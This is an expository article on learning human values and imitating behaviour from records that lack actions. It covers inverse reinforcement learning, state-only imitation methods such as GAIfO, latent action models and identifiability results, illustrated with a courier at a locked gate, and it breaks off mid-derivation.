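# Learning human values from outcomes without seeing the actions behind them

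## Records of human behaviour and what each leaves out

Inverse reinforcement learning is a set of methods for inferring what an agent wants by finding a reward that would account for its behaviour. A reward is a number that scores what happens. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward is given and the task is to find behaviour that earns as much of it as possible. Rudolf Kalman raised an early version of the inverse problem in control theory in 1964, and economists took up similar questions in the 1970s. In AI safety, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others have proposed inverse reinforcement learning as a way for machines to learn human values, which are hard to write down as a formula.

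The standard methods for learning human values assume that somebody recorded what the person did, but most traces of human life leave out the actions. A film may cut from a shut door to an open one. A visitor to a tidy room can tell that someone tidied it, but not much about how. Anyone who infers values from such traces must guess the actions from their results. The guess matters because people care about how things get done as well as what gets done.

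### A courier at a locked gate

A small example fixes the vocabulary. A courier stands with a parcel outside a locked gate, and a neighbour has the key. The courier can ask the neighbour for the key, take the key without asking, or wait. These are the probabilities:

| What the courier does | How often | Chance that the parcel then gets inside |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for the key | 0.79 | 0.9 |
| Takes the key without asking | 0.01 | 0.9 |
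| Waits | 0.20 | 0 |

The record of these deliveries shows only whether the parcel is outside or inside.

The courier is the *demonstrator*, the person whose behaviour someone records and learns from. A *state* is a description of the world at one moment. A full description of the scene at the gate would include where the key is and what the neighbour has agreed to, but the *recorded state*, the part in the data, includes only the parcel's place. An *action* is what the demonstrator does in a state, such as a movement, a request or a refusal. The *transition law*, T(s′|s,a), is the probability of each next state s′ given the present state s and the action a, shown in the last column of the table. A *policy*, π(a|s), is the probability with which an agent takes each action in each state, so the middle column is the courier's policy at the gate.

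A *reward*, r(s,a), scores an action in a state, though it may depend on the state alone. Researchers usually add a discount factor γ, with 0 ≤ γ < 1, that gives later rewards less weight. Together with the states, the actions and the probabilities of moving between states, these make up a Markov decision process. In the usual form of inverse reinforcement learning, the observer knows every part of this process except the reward, and tries to infer the reward by watching the demonstrator act.

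### From choices to a reward

An observer watching an agent that always took the best action would learn only that the chosen action was at least as good as the others. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that a constant reward makes every action optimal, so it fits any such behaviour.

Real people also make mistakes, hesitate and vary. Researchers usually account for this with the *noisy-choice model*, mostly called Boltzmann rationality in the literature, in which the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value.

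π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ)

Here exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Q(s,a) is the value of taking action a in state s and then carrying on by the same noisy rule. It is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever the action leads:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ T(s′|s,a) V(s′), summed over the next states s′.

V(s) is the value of being in state s before choosing, and equals λ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/λ), summed over the actions. It makes the probabilities add up to 1. It also includes a bonus for varied choices, which is why the agent in this model varies its choices at all. The positive number λ sets the amount of noise. When λ is large, all actions are about equally likely, and as it shrinks towards zero, the agent takes the best action almost every time.

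Dividing the probability of action a by that of action b cancels V and leaves exp((Q(s,a) − Q(s,b))/λ). With λ = 1, an action worth three points more than another is about 20 times as likely. With λ = 0.5, it is about 400 times as likely. The frequencies of choices therefore give an observer information about how much better one action is than another, which a perfect agent's choices would not.

To use this model, someone has to choose λ. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) notes that researchers often set it by rule of thumb, and finds that setting it too low, which overestimates the person's rationality, is particularly harmful to the inference. Someone also has to list the options. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), Jeon, Milli and Dragan treat a demonstration as a choice from everything the person could have done instead, a set that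 nobody wrote down and that the observer may get wrong. They still defend the model, which psychologists, economists and AI researchers all use, and derive it by assuming an agent that settles for results that are, on average, within some margin of the best.

Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay on what can go wrong in inverse reinforcement learning, set out how the pieces combine. The observer starts with a prior probability P(r) for each candidate reward, and updates it on a log of states s₀, s₁ and so on, with the actions a₀, a₁ and so on:

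P(r | log) ∝ P(r) × P(a₀|s₀,r) × P(a₁|s₁,r) × …

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Each factor after the prior is the probability of one recorded action if r were the person's reward, as given by the noisy-choice model. These factors can't be calculated without the actions.

### Four kinds of record

Records of behaviour differ in how much of this an observer has. From richest to poorest:

| Record | Actions | States | Steps in time | Transition law |
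|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log of states and actions | present | complete for the task | all | follows from the log by counting |
| State sequence | missing | complete for the task | all | has to come from elsewhere |
| Video | missing | partial views | gaps and cuts | unknown |
| Single final scene | missing | one state | none | has to come from elsewhere |

**Logs of states and actions.** An engineer can record the signals to a car's steering wheel and brake along with the car's position. A website's operator can record the page a visitor saw along with each click and scroll. In *Learning from Observation*, Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe a person who moves a robot's arm by hand while the robot records its joint angles (the states) and the torques on its joints (the actions). With a long enough log, much of the analysis is counting how often each action was taken in each state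 and which state came next. Cao and colleagues show that if every action keeps recurring in every state, the share of visits to a state in which the demonstrator took a given action converges to that action's probability under the policy. Among those visits, the share followed by a given next state converges to its probability under the transition law.

Steinhardt and Evans observe that web logs miss people who seldom use a computer, and that a company may well have a record of a student reading course notes but not of the exam or internship that the reading led to. Logs also don't record a person's beliefs, so someone acting on a false belief can seem to want something they don't want.

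**State sequences.** Delete the column of actions and neither count is possible. An observer can still count how often each state follows each other state, and with enough data that frequency settles on

P(s′|s) = Σ π(a|s) T(s′|s,a), summed over the actions.

This blends what the person tends to do with how the world tends to respond. A state sequence in this strict sense is still hard to obtain, since it needs a full description of the situation at every step. *Recent Advances in Imitation Learning from Observation* (2019) treats the frames of online videos as state information of this kind, although a frame usually shows only part of the situation.

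**Video.** Steinhardt and Evans imagine a film of two co-pilots flying a plane. Each frame shows a small part of the situation, the film often jumps forward in time, and the viewer is not given the transition law. The pilots' actions are visible in principle, but a viewer can easily miss a nudge of the controls or a nod to the other pilot. McCarthy, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Generalist Robot Learning from Internet Video*, add that video omits force and touch, and that unlabelled footage alone does not show which parts of a change came from the agent and which from the surroundings or chance. For example, if a door swings shut at the edge of the frame, a person or a draught could have closed it.

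**A single final scene.** In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) infer preferences from a single state, with no history. In their example, a robot sees a basket full of apples beside an apple tree and could reasonably infer that somebody wants apples picked. Jeon and colleagues give the example of shoes lined up at an entrance, which someone must have arranged. Such inferences depend heavily on knowing how the world works. Shah and colleagues assume a known transition law because, without one, it is hard to tell whether people produced a feature of the scene or whether it would have been there anyway.

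### Does a reflex count as an action?

With video, someone has to turn frames into actions before inference about values can start. Steinhardt and Evans argue that this step already contains assumptions about values. Suppose an attacker strikes one of the pilots, and the pilot hits back by reflex. If the blow counts as an action, the noisy-choice model treats it as evidence that the pilot preferred hitting to the alternatives. If it is more like a sneeze, it should be left out of the calculation. Philosophers and neuroscientists might look into what went on in the pilot's mind beforehand, but an off-the-shelf action classifier will label the frames "hitting" without anyone having considered whether the blow was an action. The learning algorithm cannot correct this later, because it never observes the mental processes that connect rewards to actions.

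The argument also applies to records other than video. A log of steering signals records flinches and decisions in the same column, without distinguishing them. But the log's designer knew the car's controls when choosing what to record, whereas film has no fixed list of possible actions, so whoever builds the classifier has to invent one.

One example of such an invented list comes from robotics. *Ego4WAM* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) recovers actions from first-person video by estimating the camera's path and the pose of each hand, then discarding implausible results. It describes each hand as if it were a robot's gripper, recording its orientation, the distance between the tips of the thumb and index finger, and the position of the point halfway between them. This works for folding towels, but it cannot record a request, a refusal or a promise. The records of a courier who asked for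 a key and one who just took it would therefore differ only in their hand movements.

### Why researchers want the poorer records

Records of human behaviour are attractive because there are so many of them. Supervised learning needs people to label examples for each task, while inverse reinforcement learning could use any record of human behaviour as data. Steinhardt and Evans list YouTube videos, history books and literature, which cover imagined situations as well as real ones. They think current techniques would struggle to use any of these, and that the method needs curated data for now. They considered computer logs more promising, but a log of clicks is a poor guide to what people value away from a screen.

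Robot builders want the same kind of data for a different reason. *From Human Videos to Robot Manipulation* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes robot demonstrations as costly, limited by safety and tied to one particular machine, and human video as abundant but not "action data" for robots. Sun and colleagues assembled about 12,000 hours of first-person video with usable action labels and about 120,000 more hours without them.

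Human video can help train robots even without action labels. Sun and colleagues trained a model to predict how scenes in 15,000 hours of human video would continue, without using action labels, and then trained it on robot demonstrations. Its success rate on a benchmark of robot tasks was 9.45%, against 3.15% for the same model without the human video. Training on the labelled hours with their labels, and without the prediction stage, gave 6.42%, although the two methods used different amounts of computing. *Ego Guidance* (2026) also reports gains from human video without action labels, and the gains increase with the amount of video.

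These results about skill are good evidence that a machine can learn how objects move and how tasks unfold from action-free video. Sun and colleagues measured only whether the robot finished the task, so we don't know whether anything in the model reflects what the people in the videos cared about.

Sometimes a learner loses nothing by not seeing the demonstrator's actions. Burnwal and colleagues note that a slow robot cannot copy the movements of a fast one but can try to bring about the same states. When the learner's body differs from the demonstrator's, the exact actions may be the least useful part of the record.

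### Data without actions, rewards without actions

*State-only data* are a sequence of recorded states with no record of the actions between them. They are easy to confuse with a *state-only reward*, which depends on states and gives no weight to the action taken. Using such a reward assumes that the demonstrator cares only about states, and that assumption can be false however good the data are.

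A person's reward can depend only on states even when the record includes actions, and the reverse can also happen. Cao and colleagues study state-only rewards for an observer who knows the demonstrator's whole policy, including the actions. They derive a condition that the policy must meet for any state-only reward to explain it, so an observer with that much data can check the state-only assumption. Conversely, a person may care a great deal about which action they take when the only surviving record is a list of states.

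Methods designed for data without actions tend to treat only the effects of actions as important. *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation* (2018) is an example. It builds on imitation methods that assign a cost (a reward with the sign reversed) to each pair of state and action. Nobody can compute the demonstrator's average cost without knowing their actions, so the paper assigns costs to pairs of successive states instead. Its stated aim is for the imitator's actions to have the same effect on the environment as the demonstrator's, whether or not the actions are the same. That is probably all anyone wants from a robot learning to walk. But it is a strong claim that a person values only the effects of their actions, and this method assumes it because the data didn't include the actions.

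The courier's record is state-only data because it contains only the parcel's location. The courier may still care whether they ask for a key or take one without asking.

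## Copying behaviour from state sequences

A machine can learn from the courier's deliveries by copying the behaviour, without anyone working out which rewards would explain them. When the record includes actions, the simplest way to do this is behavioural cloning, which fits a model to predict the demonstrator's action from the state. If the record has no actions, the model has nothing to predict. Two methods from 2018 address this, one by guessing the missing actions and the other by learning without them. Roboticists still use both.

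### Guessing the actions

Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Behavioral Cloning from Observation*, let the learner find out for itself what its actions do:

1. The learner acts at random and logs each state, the action it took and the next state.
2. From this log it fits a model of the inverse dynamics, the probability of each action given the state before it and the state after it.
3. It applies the model to the demonstrations and labels every transition with the likeliest action.
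4. It clones the labelled demonstrations as if the labels were real.

In an optional fifth step, the learner tries out its new policy, adds the results to the log and goes round again.

The tests used simulators, and the demonstrators were trained programs. The method learned the inverse dynamics from 1,000 random steps for balancing a pole on a cart, and from 500,000 for making a four-legged "ant" run. It balanced the pole as well as the demonstrator did, and came close to a leading method that saw the actions on the ant task. It did worse than its rivals at driving a car to a target. The method did nearly all its practice before seeing a demonstration. Two rival methods needed at least 40 times as many steps in the simulator to perform as well.

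The weak point is the labelling. Inverse dynamics depend on the agent as well as on the world:

P(a|s,s′) = π(a|s) T(s′|s,a) / Σ π(b|s) T(s′|s,b), summed over the actions b.

When the courier's parcel gets inside, the courier has asked for the key in 98.75% of cases (0.79 out of 0.80). For a learner that tries asking, taking and waiting equally often, asking and taking explain a delivery equally well. The learner then labels every successful delivery with whichever of the two is slightly ahead in its log by chance.

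Suppose the learner labels successful requests for the key as taking it. The cloned policy then takes the key 72% of the time and never asks. It also waits too often, because failed requests look like waiting and are labelled that way. As a result, the parcel gets inside only 65% of the time, compared with 72% for the courier. Repeating the process with the learner's new experience doesn't help, because that experience contains plenty of taking and no asking. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning from Observations by Minimizing Inverse Dynamics Disagreement*, make the general objection that the learner needs the right policy before it can get the right inverse model.

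This matters less for a robot arm, where one command usually accounts for a small movement much better than the others. *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback* (2026) still describes the same method of running the robot, fitting the inverse dynamics and labelling the demonstrated motions.

### Matching the transitions

Cloning has another weakness, with or without recorded actions. A small mistake can take the learner into a state that no demonstration covers, where it is likely to make a bigger one. *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation* (GAIfO) addresses this by having the learner practise, and it needs no action labels. It adapts generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a 2016 method by Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon.

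In GAIfO, the learner acts for a while, and a classifier learns to distinguish the learner's state transitions from the demonstrator's. The classifier's output D(s,s′) is near 1 for transitions that look like the learner's and near 0 for those that look like the demonstrator's. The learner's reward is −log D(s,s′), which is high for transitions that look like the demonstrator's, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to increase it. Training alternates between the classifier and the policy until the classifier is no more accurate than chance. At that point the learner produces every transition as often as the demonstrator does. GAIL works the same way, except that its classifier takes state-action pairs as input.

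On simulated hopping and walking, where the learner has to stand up before it can move forward, GAIfO did about as well as GAIL. Behavioural cloning from observation did poorly, probably because the cloned policy drifted from the demonstrated behaviour early and could not recover.

The classifier needs two successive states as input. Burnwal and colleagues give the example of a demonstrator who moves clockwise round a circle and an imitator who moves anticlockwise. Both visit every point equally often, so comparing single states shows no difference between them. Yang and colleagues tested a single-state version of GAIfO on a simulated running task, where it scored 2,897, compared with 3,955 for the version that used pairs.

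But even pairs of states don't determine the policy, because several policies can produce the same transitions. The GAIfO paper calls this "acceptable", since its aim is to reproduce effects.

### An imitator that takes the key

An imitator could swap the probabilities of two of the courier's actions, so that it takes the key without asking with probability 0.79, asks with probability 0.01 and waits with probability 0.20. The parcel would get inside with probability 0.9 × 0.80 = 0.72, as it does for the courier. A classifier whose only input is the parcel's location therefore cannot distinguish the two, however many deliveries it is given.

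The usual measure of the difference between two probability distributions p and q is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) ln(p(x)/q(x)), summed over the possibilities x.

It is zero when the distributions are the same and large when p often produces things that q rarely does. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Between the imitator's transitions and the courier's, the divergence is zero. Between their actions it is

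0.79 ln(0.79/0.01) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.79) + 0.20 ln(0.20/0.20) = 0.78 × ln 79 ≈ 3.41 nats.

For an observer trying to tell from the imitator's actions which of the two it is, each decision multiplies the odds in favour of the right answer by a geometric average of about 30.

Yang and colleagues proved a theorem that accounts for this difference. Let p describe the imitator and q the demonstrator, and let p(s,a) be how often the imitator is in state s and takes action a, with later visits discounted. If both agents live under the same transition law, then

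D(p(s,a) ‖ q(s,a)) = D(p(s,s′) ‖ q(s,s′)) + D(p(a|s,s′) ‖ q(a|s,s′)).

GAIL trains the imitator to reduce the left side, and GAIfO trains it to reduce the first term on the right. (Both methods actually use a related measure of divergence, for which the equation holds approximately.) The last term is the *inverse dynamics disagreement*. It measures how much the two agents' inverse dynamics differ for the same transition, averaged over the transitions that the imitator makes.

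The proof uses triples of state, action and next state. The probability of a triple is p(s,a) × T(s′|s,a) for the imitator and q(s,a) × T(s′|s,a) for the demonstrator. T cancels in their ratio, so the divergence over triples equals the divergence over state–action pairs. The imitator's probability also equals p(s,s′) × p(a|s,s′), and the demonstrator's factors the same way. The logarithm of the ratio is therefore a sum, which gives the two terms on the right.

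For the courier and the imitator, all 3.41 nats are inverse dynamics disagreement. Successful deliveries account for 3.07 nats, because the courier nearly always asked and the imitator nearly always took. The other 0.34 comes from failed attempts, where the parcel stays outside.

A divergence is never negative, so an imitator that matches the demonstrator's actions must also match the transitions, but the reverse doesn't always hold. The gap is zero when only one action can lead from any given s to s′, because the transition then determines the action no matter which agent took it, and the two agents' inverse dynamics are the same.

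Yang and colleagues tested this in a small maze. Reaching the goal earns 100 points, and each ordinary step costs 1. They then added alternative ways to make each move, which lead to the same square but cost 5. The imitators never saw the points. These are the average scores:

| Ways to make each move | 1 | 2 | 4 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL, which sees actions | 86.0 | 70.4 | 68.7 | 69.0 |
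| GAIfO, which sees only states | 86.8 | 55.7 | 48.3 | 28.3 |
| Yang and colleagues' method, which sees only states | 87.3 | 65.0 | 56.0 | 49.0 |

The moves that carry a larger penalty resemble taking the key, because they get the same result by a means the demonstrator has a reason to avoid. Seeing the actions gives no advantage when there is only one way to make each move, but gives an advantage of about 41 points when there are 11. GAIL's scores also fall, so part of GAIfO's decline comes from the task getting harder for both methods.

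The third row shows a partial remedy. Yang and colleagues proved that, once the transitions match, the disagreement is at most a constant minus the entropy (a measure of variety) of the imitator's states and actions. Their method therefore adds a reward for variety, which limits the damage from a wrong guess but adds no information about what the demonstrator did. At the gate, the most varied policy that still matches the transitions asks 40% of the time, takes 40% and waits 20%. Its divergence from the courier is 1.20 nats, well below 3.41, but it is 40 times as likely as the courier to take the key without asking.

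### Are observation and demonstration almost equivalent?

Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *On the Guaranteed Almost Equivalence between Imitation Learning from Observation and Demonstration*, argue that the gap between the two hardly exists for most robots. Their main theorem concerns deterministic robot tasks, in which an action taken in a given state always has the same result. They conclude that learning from observation need not reduce performance in such tasks.

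The proof starts from determinism, which simplifies the inverse dynamics. The probability that an agent took action a becomes π(a|s) divided by the total probability of all the actions that lead from s to s′. The demonstrator's policy is unknown, so the authors reason that they can guarantee agreement only if exactly one action leads from s to s′. They then use mechanics to argue that robots meet this condition. A robot's motion follows the equation

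M(q)q̈ + C(q,q̇)q̇ + G(q) = u.

Here q stands for the positions of the joints, q̇ for their velocities and q̈ for their accelerations. M describes the robot's inertia, C the forces that arise from its own motion, G gravity, and u the forces that the motors apply. If the state includes positions and velocities, and the time steps are short, the change in velocity gives the acceleration. M is invertible, so the acceleration gives u. The action is defined as u, so the transition reveals it.

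So the result depends on each transition having only one action that can produce it, which determinism doesn't guarantee. If the courier's world is deterministic, so that asking and taking always get the parcel inside and waiting never does, the courier and the imitator both succeed with probability 0.80. Neither policy has changed, so their transitions still match perfectly and their actions still differ by 3.41 nats. The maze was also deterministic, and the gap there reached 41 points.

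Yang and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues rely on the same condition, that only one action could have led from each state to the next, but they disagree about how often it holds. Cheng and colleagues call Yang and colleagues' condition harsh and say they do without it, because they allow the same action to produce many different transitions. Yang and colleagues' proof also allows this, and the single-action condition it needs is the one Cheng and colleagues set out to prove for robots.

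It fails for some robots. Yang and colleagues mention robotic hands with more joints than a movement requires, where countless combinations of forces produce the same change of pose. Contact with other objects is another problem. A locked gate stays shut whether a robot pushes it with ten newtons or twenty, and the equation above has no term for the gate's opposing force.

Cheng and colleagues extend their result to robots with a little randomness by assuming that all the actions that could explain a transition are close together, and that a policy gives neighbouring actions similar probabilities. These assumptions are reasonable for two slightly different torques, but they don't work for asking for the parcel and taking it, which are different kinds of act that move it to the same place.

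The two groups' results conflict. On a simulated one-legged hopper, Cheng and colleagues report 3,252 points for GAIfO and 3,230 for GAIL, with similarly close scores on their other tasks. Yang and colleagues report 1,021 for GAIfO and 3,250 for GAIL on the hopper. Cheng and colleagues attribute such gaps to unstable training and implementation details, and show that both methods perform much worse when the inputs aren't rescaled.

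Yang and colleagues are probably right about the hopper. A simulated robot with one motor per joint has close to one action per transition, so their theorem implies only a small gap there. The maze is better evidence for the effect of hidden actions, because only the number of equivalent actions changed between its versions.

Learning from states alone can be much harder than learning from states and actions, even when the target is the same, because a learner that doesn't see the action can't copy it and has to find one that leads to the next state. *MobILE* (2021) proves that learning without the actions can require exponentially more experience, and that the learner has to explore systematically to do nearly as well as possible.

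Even without actions, a demonstration can greatly reduce the number of attempts a learner needs. *Provably Efficient Imitation Learning from Observation Alone* (2019) constructs a family of deterministic problems with two actions and H steps. Without a demonstration, reinforcement learning needs a number of attempts that grows like 2 to the power H, which is over a million for 20 steps. With a single state-only demonstration, the number needed grows only in proportion to H, because the learner can try both actions at each step and keep the one that leads to the demonstrated state.

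All of this assumes that the learner can reach the demonstrator's states. *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch* (Takebayashi, Perantoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated point that learned to cross a plane from 20 demonstrations, half of them faster than the point could move. Plain GAIfO reached the goal in 15% of trials. The paper's version, which gives less weight to demonstrated transitions unlike anything the learner has experienced, reached it in 90%. This weighting reduces the influence of demonstrations the learner cannot follow, but it gives no information about what the demonstrator would object to.

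### What a robot learns from video without actions

The Ego4WAM experiments by Sun and colleagues apply state-only learning on a much larger scale. Their model has one part that predicts the next frames of a video and another that produces robot movements. Training the first part on human video without action labels tripled the robot's overall success rate. It helped most on tasks that need precision, where success rose from 1.25% to 16.25%.

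In another variant, the part that produces movements could also use the predicted frames. This raised overall success from 9.45% to 14.35%, which suggests that the robot was using what the model had learned about how scenes unfold. Performance did not improve on tasks with open-ended instructions, but the model was not designed for them.

The robot still needed demonstrations with recorded actions, because video of human hands doesn't show which motor commands would move a gripper the same way. Some other methods try to get more information from the video by using *latent actions*, codes that a model learns to represent whatever caused the change between two observations.

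This kind of skill is not evidence that the robot has learned what the people in the videos value. Training on video teaches the model to predict what happens next. It learns as much about liquids from a person knocking over a glass as from a person pouring one carefully, and it can predict both scenes well without representing which result anyone wanted.

The test scores don't measure values either. In one test, a real robot earns 25 points for each of three objects it places in a basket, and another 25 if it grasps all three at the first attempt. The score doesn't depend on whose objects they are or whether anyone minds the robot taking them. Under this scoring, the courier and the imitator who takes the key would get the same score, since each gets the parcel inside 72% of the time.

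## When hidden actions can be recovered

Behavioural cloning from observation needs a robot that can try out its own actions. Someone who has only videos can't experiment, and may not know which actions were available to the people in them. A latent action model learns codes from the videos alone, and researchers later try to match these codes to real actions. Whether the codes correspond to what people did depends on what the camera captured and how those people behaved.

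### How a latent action model learns

An early example is LAPO, which Dominik Schmidt and Minqi Jiang introduced in *Learning to Act without Actions*. Lachapelle (2025), in *On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies*, sets out its three stages:

1. An encoder receives the current frame and the next frame and produces a code. A decoder receives the current frame and the code and tries to reproduce the next frame. Training adjusts both to reduce the squared difference between the decoder's output and the real next frame.
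2. The encoder labels every transition in the videos with a code, and a policy learns to predict the code from the current frame alone.
3. A much smaller set of recordings that include actions teaches a last component to translate codes into actions.

*Segment to Focus* (2026) explains why the code should reflect the agent's actions. The encoder and the decoder both receive the current frame, but only the encoder receives the next one, so it has to compress the difference between the frames into the code. If nothing else in the scene moves, the agent's action is the most compact description of that difference.

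An older method, video pre-training, uses the labelled recordings at the start instead. Bowen Baker and colleagues developed it in 2022 for the game Minecraft. It trains an inverse dynamics model on a small amount of labelled gameplay, then uses that model to label a large collection of internet videos for a policy to learn from (Schur, 2026, *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity*). This works only with a known list of actions, which exists for Minecraft, where players use a keyboard and mouse, but not for daily life. LAPO doesn't need such a list until its last stage.

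### Conditions for a faithful code

Lachapelle asks when the codes would match the actions one to one. Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if unlimited data and the stated assumptions would determine it, apart from specified differences such as which code goes with which action. The analysis assumes a finite list of actions and a deterministic world, in which the current frame x and the action a determine the next frame, g(x,a). Lachapelle adds a penalty for uncertainty to LAPO's training so that the encoder assigns a single code to each transition. The encoder and decoder must also vary continuously with their inputs.

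With no limit on the codes, the encoder can learn to copy the whole next frame into the code, and the decoder can copy it out again. This reconstructs the frame perfectly, but the code doesn't isolate the action. Lachapelle therefore allows only a finite list of codes, at least as long as the list of actions, and suggests that the result explains why such lists work well in practice.

Four more conditions concern the world and the demonstrator. One is that the effect of each action has to change smoothly with the state. If the effect jumped, the transitions on either side of the jump would form separate groups, and the encoder could give the same action a different code in each group.

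Different actions must also have different effects in every state. The encoder receives only the two frames, so if asking for a key and taking it lead to the same next frame, it has no basis for giving them different codes. (In a deterministic world, this is also the condition for zero inverse dynamics disagreement.)

The states in which the demonstrator takes a given action must form one connected region. Lachapelle's example is a machine that can move left or right. Code 1 could mean left in one state and right in another, and code 2 the reverse. If the demonstrator moves left in two separate regions and never in between, the code for "left" can differ between the two regions.

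For any two actions, there must also be a situation in which the demonstrator might take either. Suppose a courier always asks for the key at one gate and always takes it at another, and the film shows the difference between asking and taking. The current frame shows which gate it is, so the decoder can predict what comes next without the code, and one code can serve for both actions. If a demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation, the decoder never needs the code, and the encoder can give every transition the same one. Some inconsistency in people's behaviour therefore helps in recovering their actions, as it does in the noisy-choice model.

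The proof starts from the fact that a perfect reconstruction with no uncertainty is possible under these conditions, so the best solution achieves it and gives every transition one definite code. Because the code can't jump, it can't change within a connected set of transitions, so each action keeps a single code. Two actions can't share a code, because in a situation where the demonstrator takes both, the decoder would produce the same next frame for both. Their effects differ, so the reconstruction would not be perfect.

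When the theorem applies, the labelled recordings are needed only to learn which action each code stands for. If the same code stood for different actions in different states, learning the mapping would probably take more labels.

The courier's deliveries violate the theorem's assumptions in two ways. Asking and taking have the same recorded effect, and the world isn't deterministic, because one attempt in ten fails.

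### Choice or chance?

Schur drops the assumption of a deterministic world and shows how much becomes ambiguous without it. For example, a film might show a television whose channel changes from time to time. The set may be broken and changing channels by itself, or someone off camera may be using a remote control, and the film would look the same either way.

An example with two possible next states, each following half the time, is enough to prove that one person's data can't settle what hidden actions do. In one explanation, the person chooses between two actions with equal probability, and each action always leads to its own state. In another, the person chooses the same way, but each action leads to its own state only three times in four and to the other state the rest of the time. Both explanations produce the same half-and-half split, so observing the same person for longer can't show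 which is right.

The ambiguity carries over to values. The courier's parcel gets inside 72% of the time. If asking and taking count as one action, trying, the courier may try 72% of the time and always succeed, or try 90% of the time and succeed in 80% of attempts. If there is a single decision, trying has no penalty, waiting has no reward and λ = 1, then under the noisy-choice model a delivered parcel is worth ln(0.72/0.28) ≈ 0.94 points to the courier in the first case and ln(0.90/0.10)/0.80 ≈ 2.75 points in the second, almost three times as much.

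### Comparing several people

Schur proposes comparing people. If the channel changes equally often whoever is watching, the television is probably changing it on its own. If it changes more often for some viewers than for others, the viewers must be influencing it. The data contain no actions, but they must show which person produced each transition.

For a given current state, let each column of a matrix P belong to one demonstrator and list the probabilities of the possible next states. Then

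P = TΠ.

Each column of T gives the probabilities of the next states after one action, and each column of Π gives one demonstrator's policy. An observer can estimate P by counting and wants to recover T and Π. Here is P for three couriers, whose attempts all succeed 90% of the time:

| | Never tries | Tries half the time | Always tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parcel gets inside | 0 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| Parcel stays outside | 1 | 0.55 | 0.10 |

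The observer knows the numbers but not the headings, and more than one factorisation fits the numbers. For example, the couriers might try 0%, 45% and 90% of the time and succeed whenever they try. Schur's rule chooses the factorisation with the smallest det(TᵀT), which measures how far apart the effects of the actions are. This determinant is 1 if attempts always succeed and 0.81 if they succeed 90% of the time. A lower success rate would make the third courier's record impossible, so the rule selects 90%, which is correct. Schur describes the rule as a conservative principle that attributes to actions only the variation needed to explain the differences between people.

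The rule depends on those differences being large. The number of demonstrators and the number of possible next states must each be at least the number of actions, which the observer must know. The effects of the actions must be linearly independent, meaning that no action's effect is a weighted combination of the others'. The policies must also be "sufficiently scattered", a geometric condition on how widely they spread, which implies that for every action, some demonstrator never takes it in that state.

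This last requirement is demanding. Suppose the courier who always tries is replaced with the original courier, who tries 80% of the time and delivers 72% of the parcels. The explanation with the smallest determinant is now one in which this courier always tries and attempts succeed only 72% of the time. Because nobody in the data tries every time, the method wrongly counts the parcels this courier didn't try to deliver as failed attempts.

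When the conditions hold, Schur proves that unlimited data determine both the effects and the policies, except for the names of the actions. If the effects change continuously over a connected set of states, the names stay consistent from one state to another, and a few labelled actions are enough to identify them in every state. Otherwise, the names might differ between states.

The method can't distinguish asking for the key from taking it, because their columns in T are identical. It can recover only their shared effect and their combined probability, which is 0.80 for the original courier. Observing more couriers wouldn't separate the two actions, but a richer record might. For example, if the record included the neighbour's complaints, the two actions would have different recorded effects.

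### When people differ in more than their choices

Schur's method assumes that who someone is affects the next state only through the action they choose, so two people who take the same action in the same state must have the same probability of reaching each next state. This is reasonable for viewers pressing buttons on the same remote control, but many differences between people violate it.

Suppose two people push a stiff gate every time they reach it. The stronger one gets it open 90% of the time and the weaker one 45%. An observer who sees only the outcomes, and assumes both people are equally likely to succeed when they push, will conclude that the weaker person pushes half as often. Tools have a similar effect. A courier with a trolley delivers more heavy parcels than one without, and so appears to try more often.

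Differences in status can be harder to notice, because the obstacle is another person's response. If two couriers ask a neighbour for a key equally often, but the neighbour agrees to nine in ten requests from the one in uniform and three in ten from the one in ordinary clothes, the second courier will seem to ask a third as often. In each of these cases, the method underestimates how often the disadvantaged person tries, so reward inference based on the recovered actions would underestimate how much that person wanted the result. More data would make the estimates more precise without correcting this error, which would mostly affect people with less strength, money or standing.

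The obvious fix is to include strength, tools and status in the recorded state, so that the observer compares only people who face the same odds. Each group then needs enough variety of its own, including, for each action, some people who never take it. Someone must also know in advance which differences matter.

### Governors who may be shirking

Economists know this problem well. Lenders can't watch how borrowers invest, and voters can't see how hard politicians work. In *Identification and Estimation of Dynamic Structural Models with Unobserved Choices*, Hu and Xin (2019) recover hidden choices by comparing behaviour at different times. For example, an executive close to retirement may put in less effort than before, even though the same effort would still produce the same result.

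In the basic model, a person chooses between effort and shirking, and the outcome is a number such as a firm's revenue. The next outcome depends only on the current one and the choice, and this rule stays the same over time. The choice shifts the average next outcome, and the random noise around that average has the same distribution under both choices. People with the same current outcome must also choose effort more often in some periods than in others.

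Let m₁ be the average next outcome after effort and m₀ the average after shirking, for people starting from the same current outcome. If they choose effort with probability p, the overall average is

μ = p m₁ + (1 − p) m₀.

One average can't separate p from m₁ and m₀, so Hu and Xin also use the variance and the skew of the outcomes. The noise contributes equally to these in every period, and subtracting one period from another removes its contribution. Suppose the averages in two periods are 2.6 and 2.0 and the variances are 1.64 and 2.00. Then

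m₁ + m₀ = (1.64 − 2.00 + 2.6² − 2.0²) / (2.6 − 2.0) = 4.

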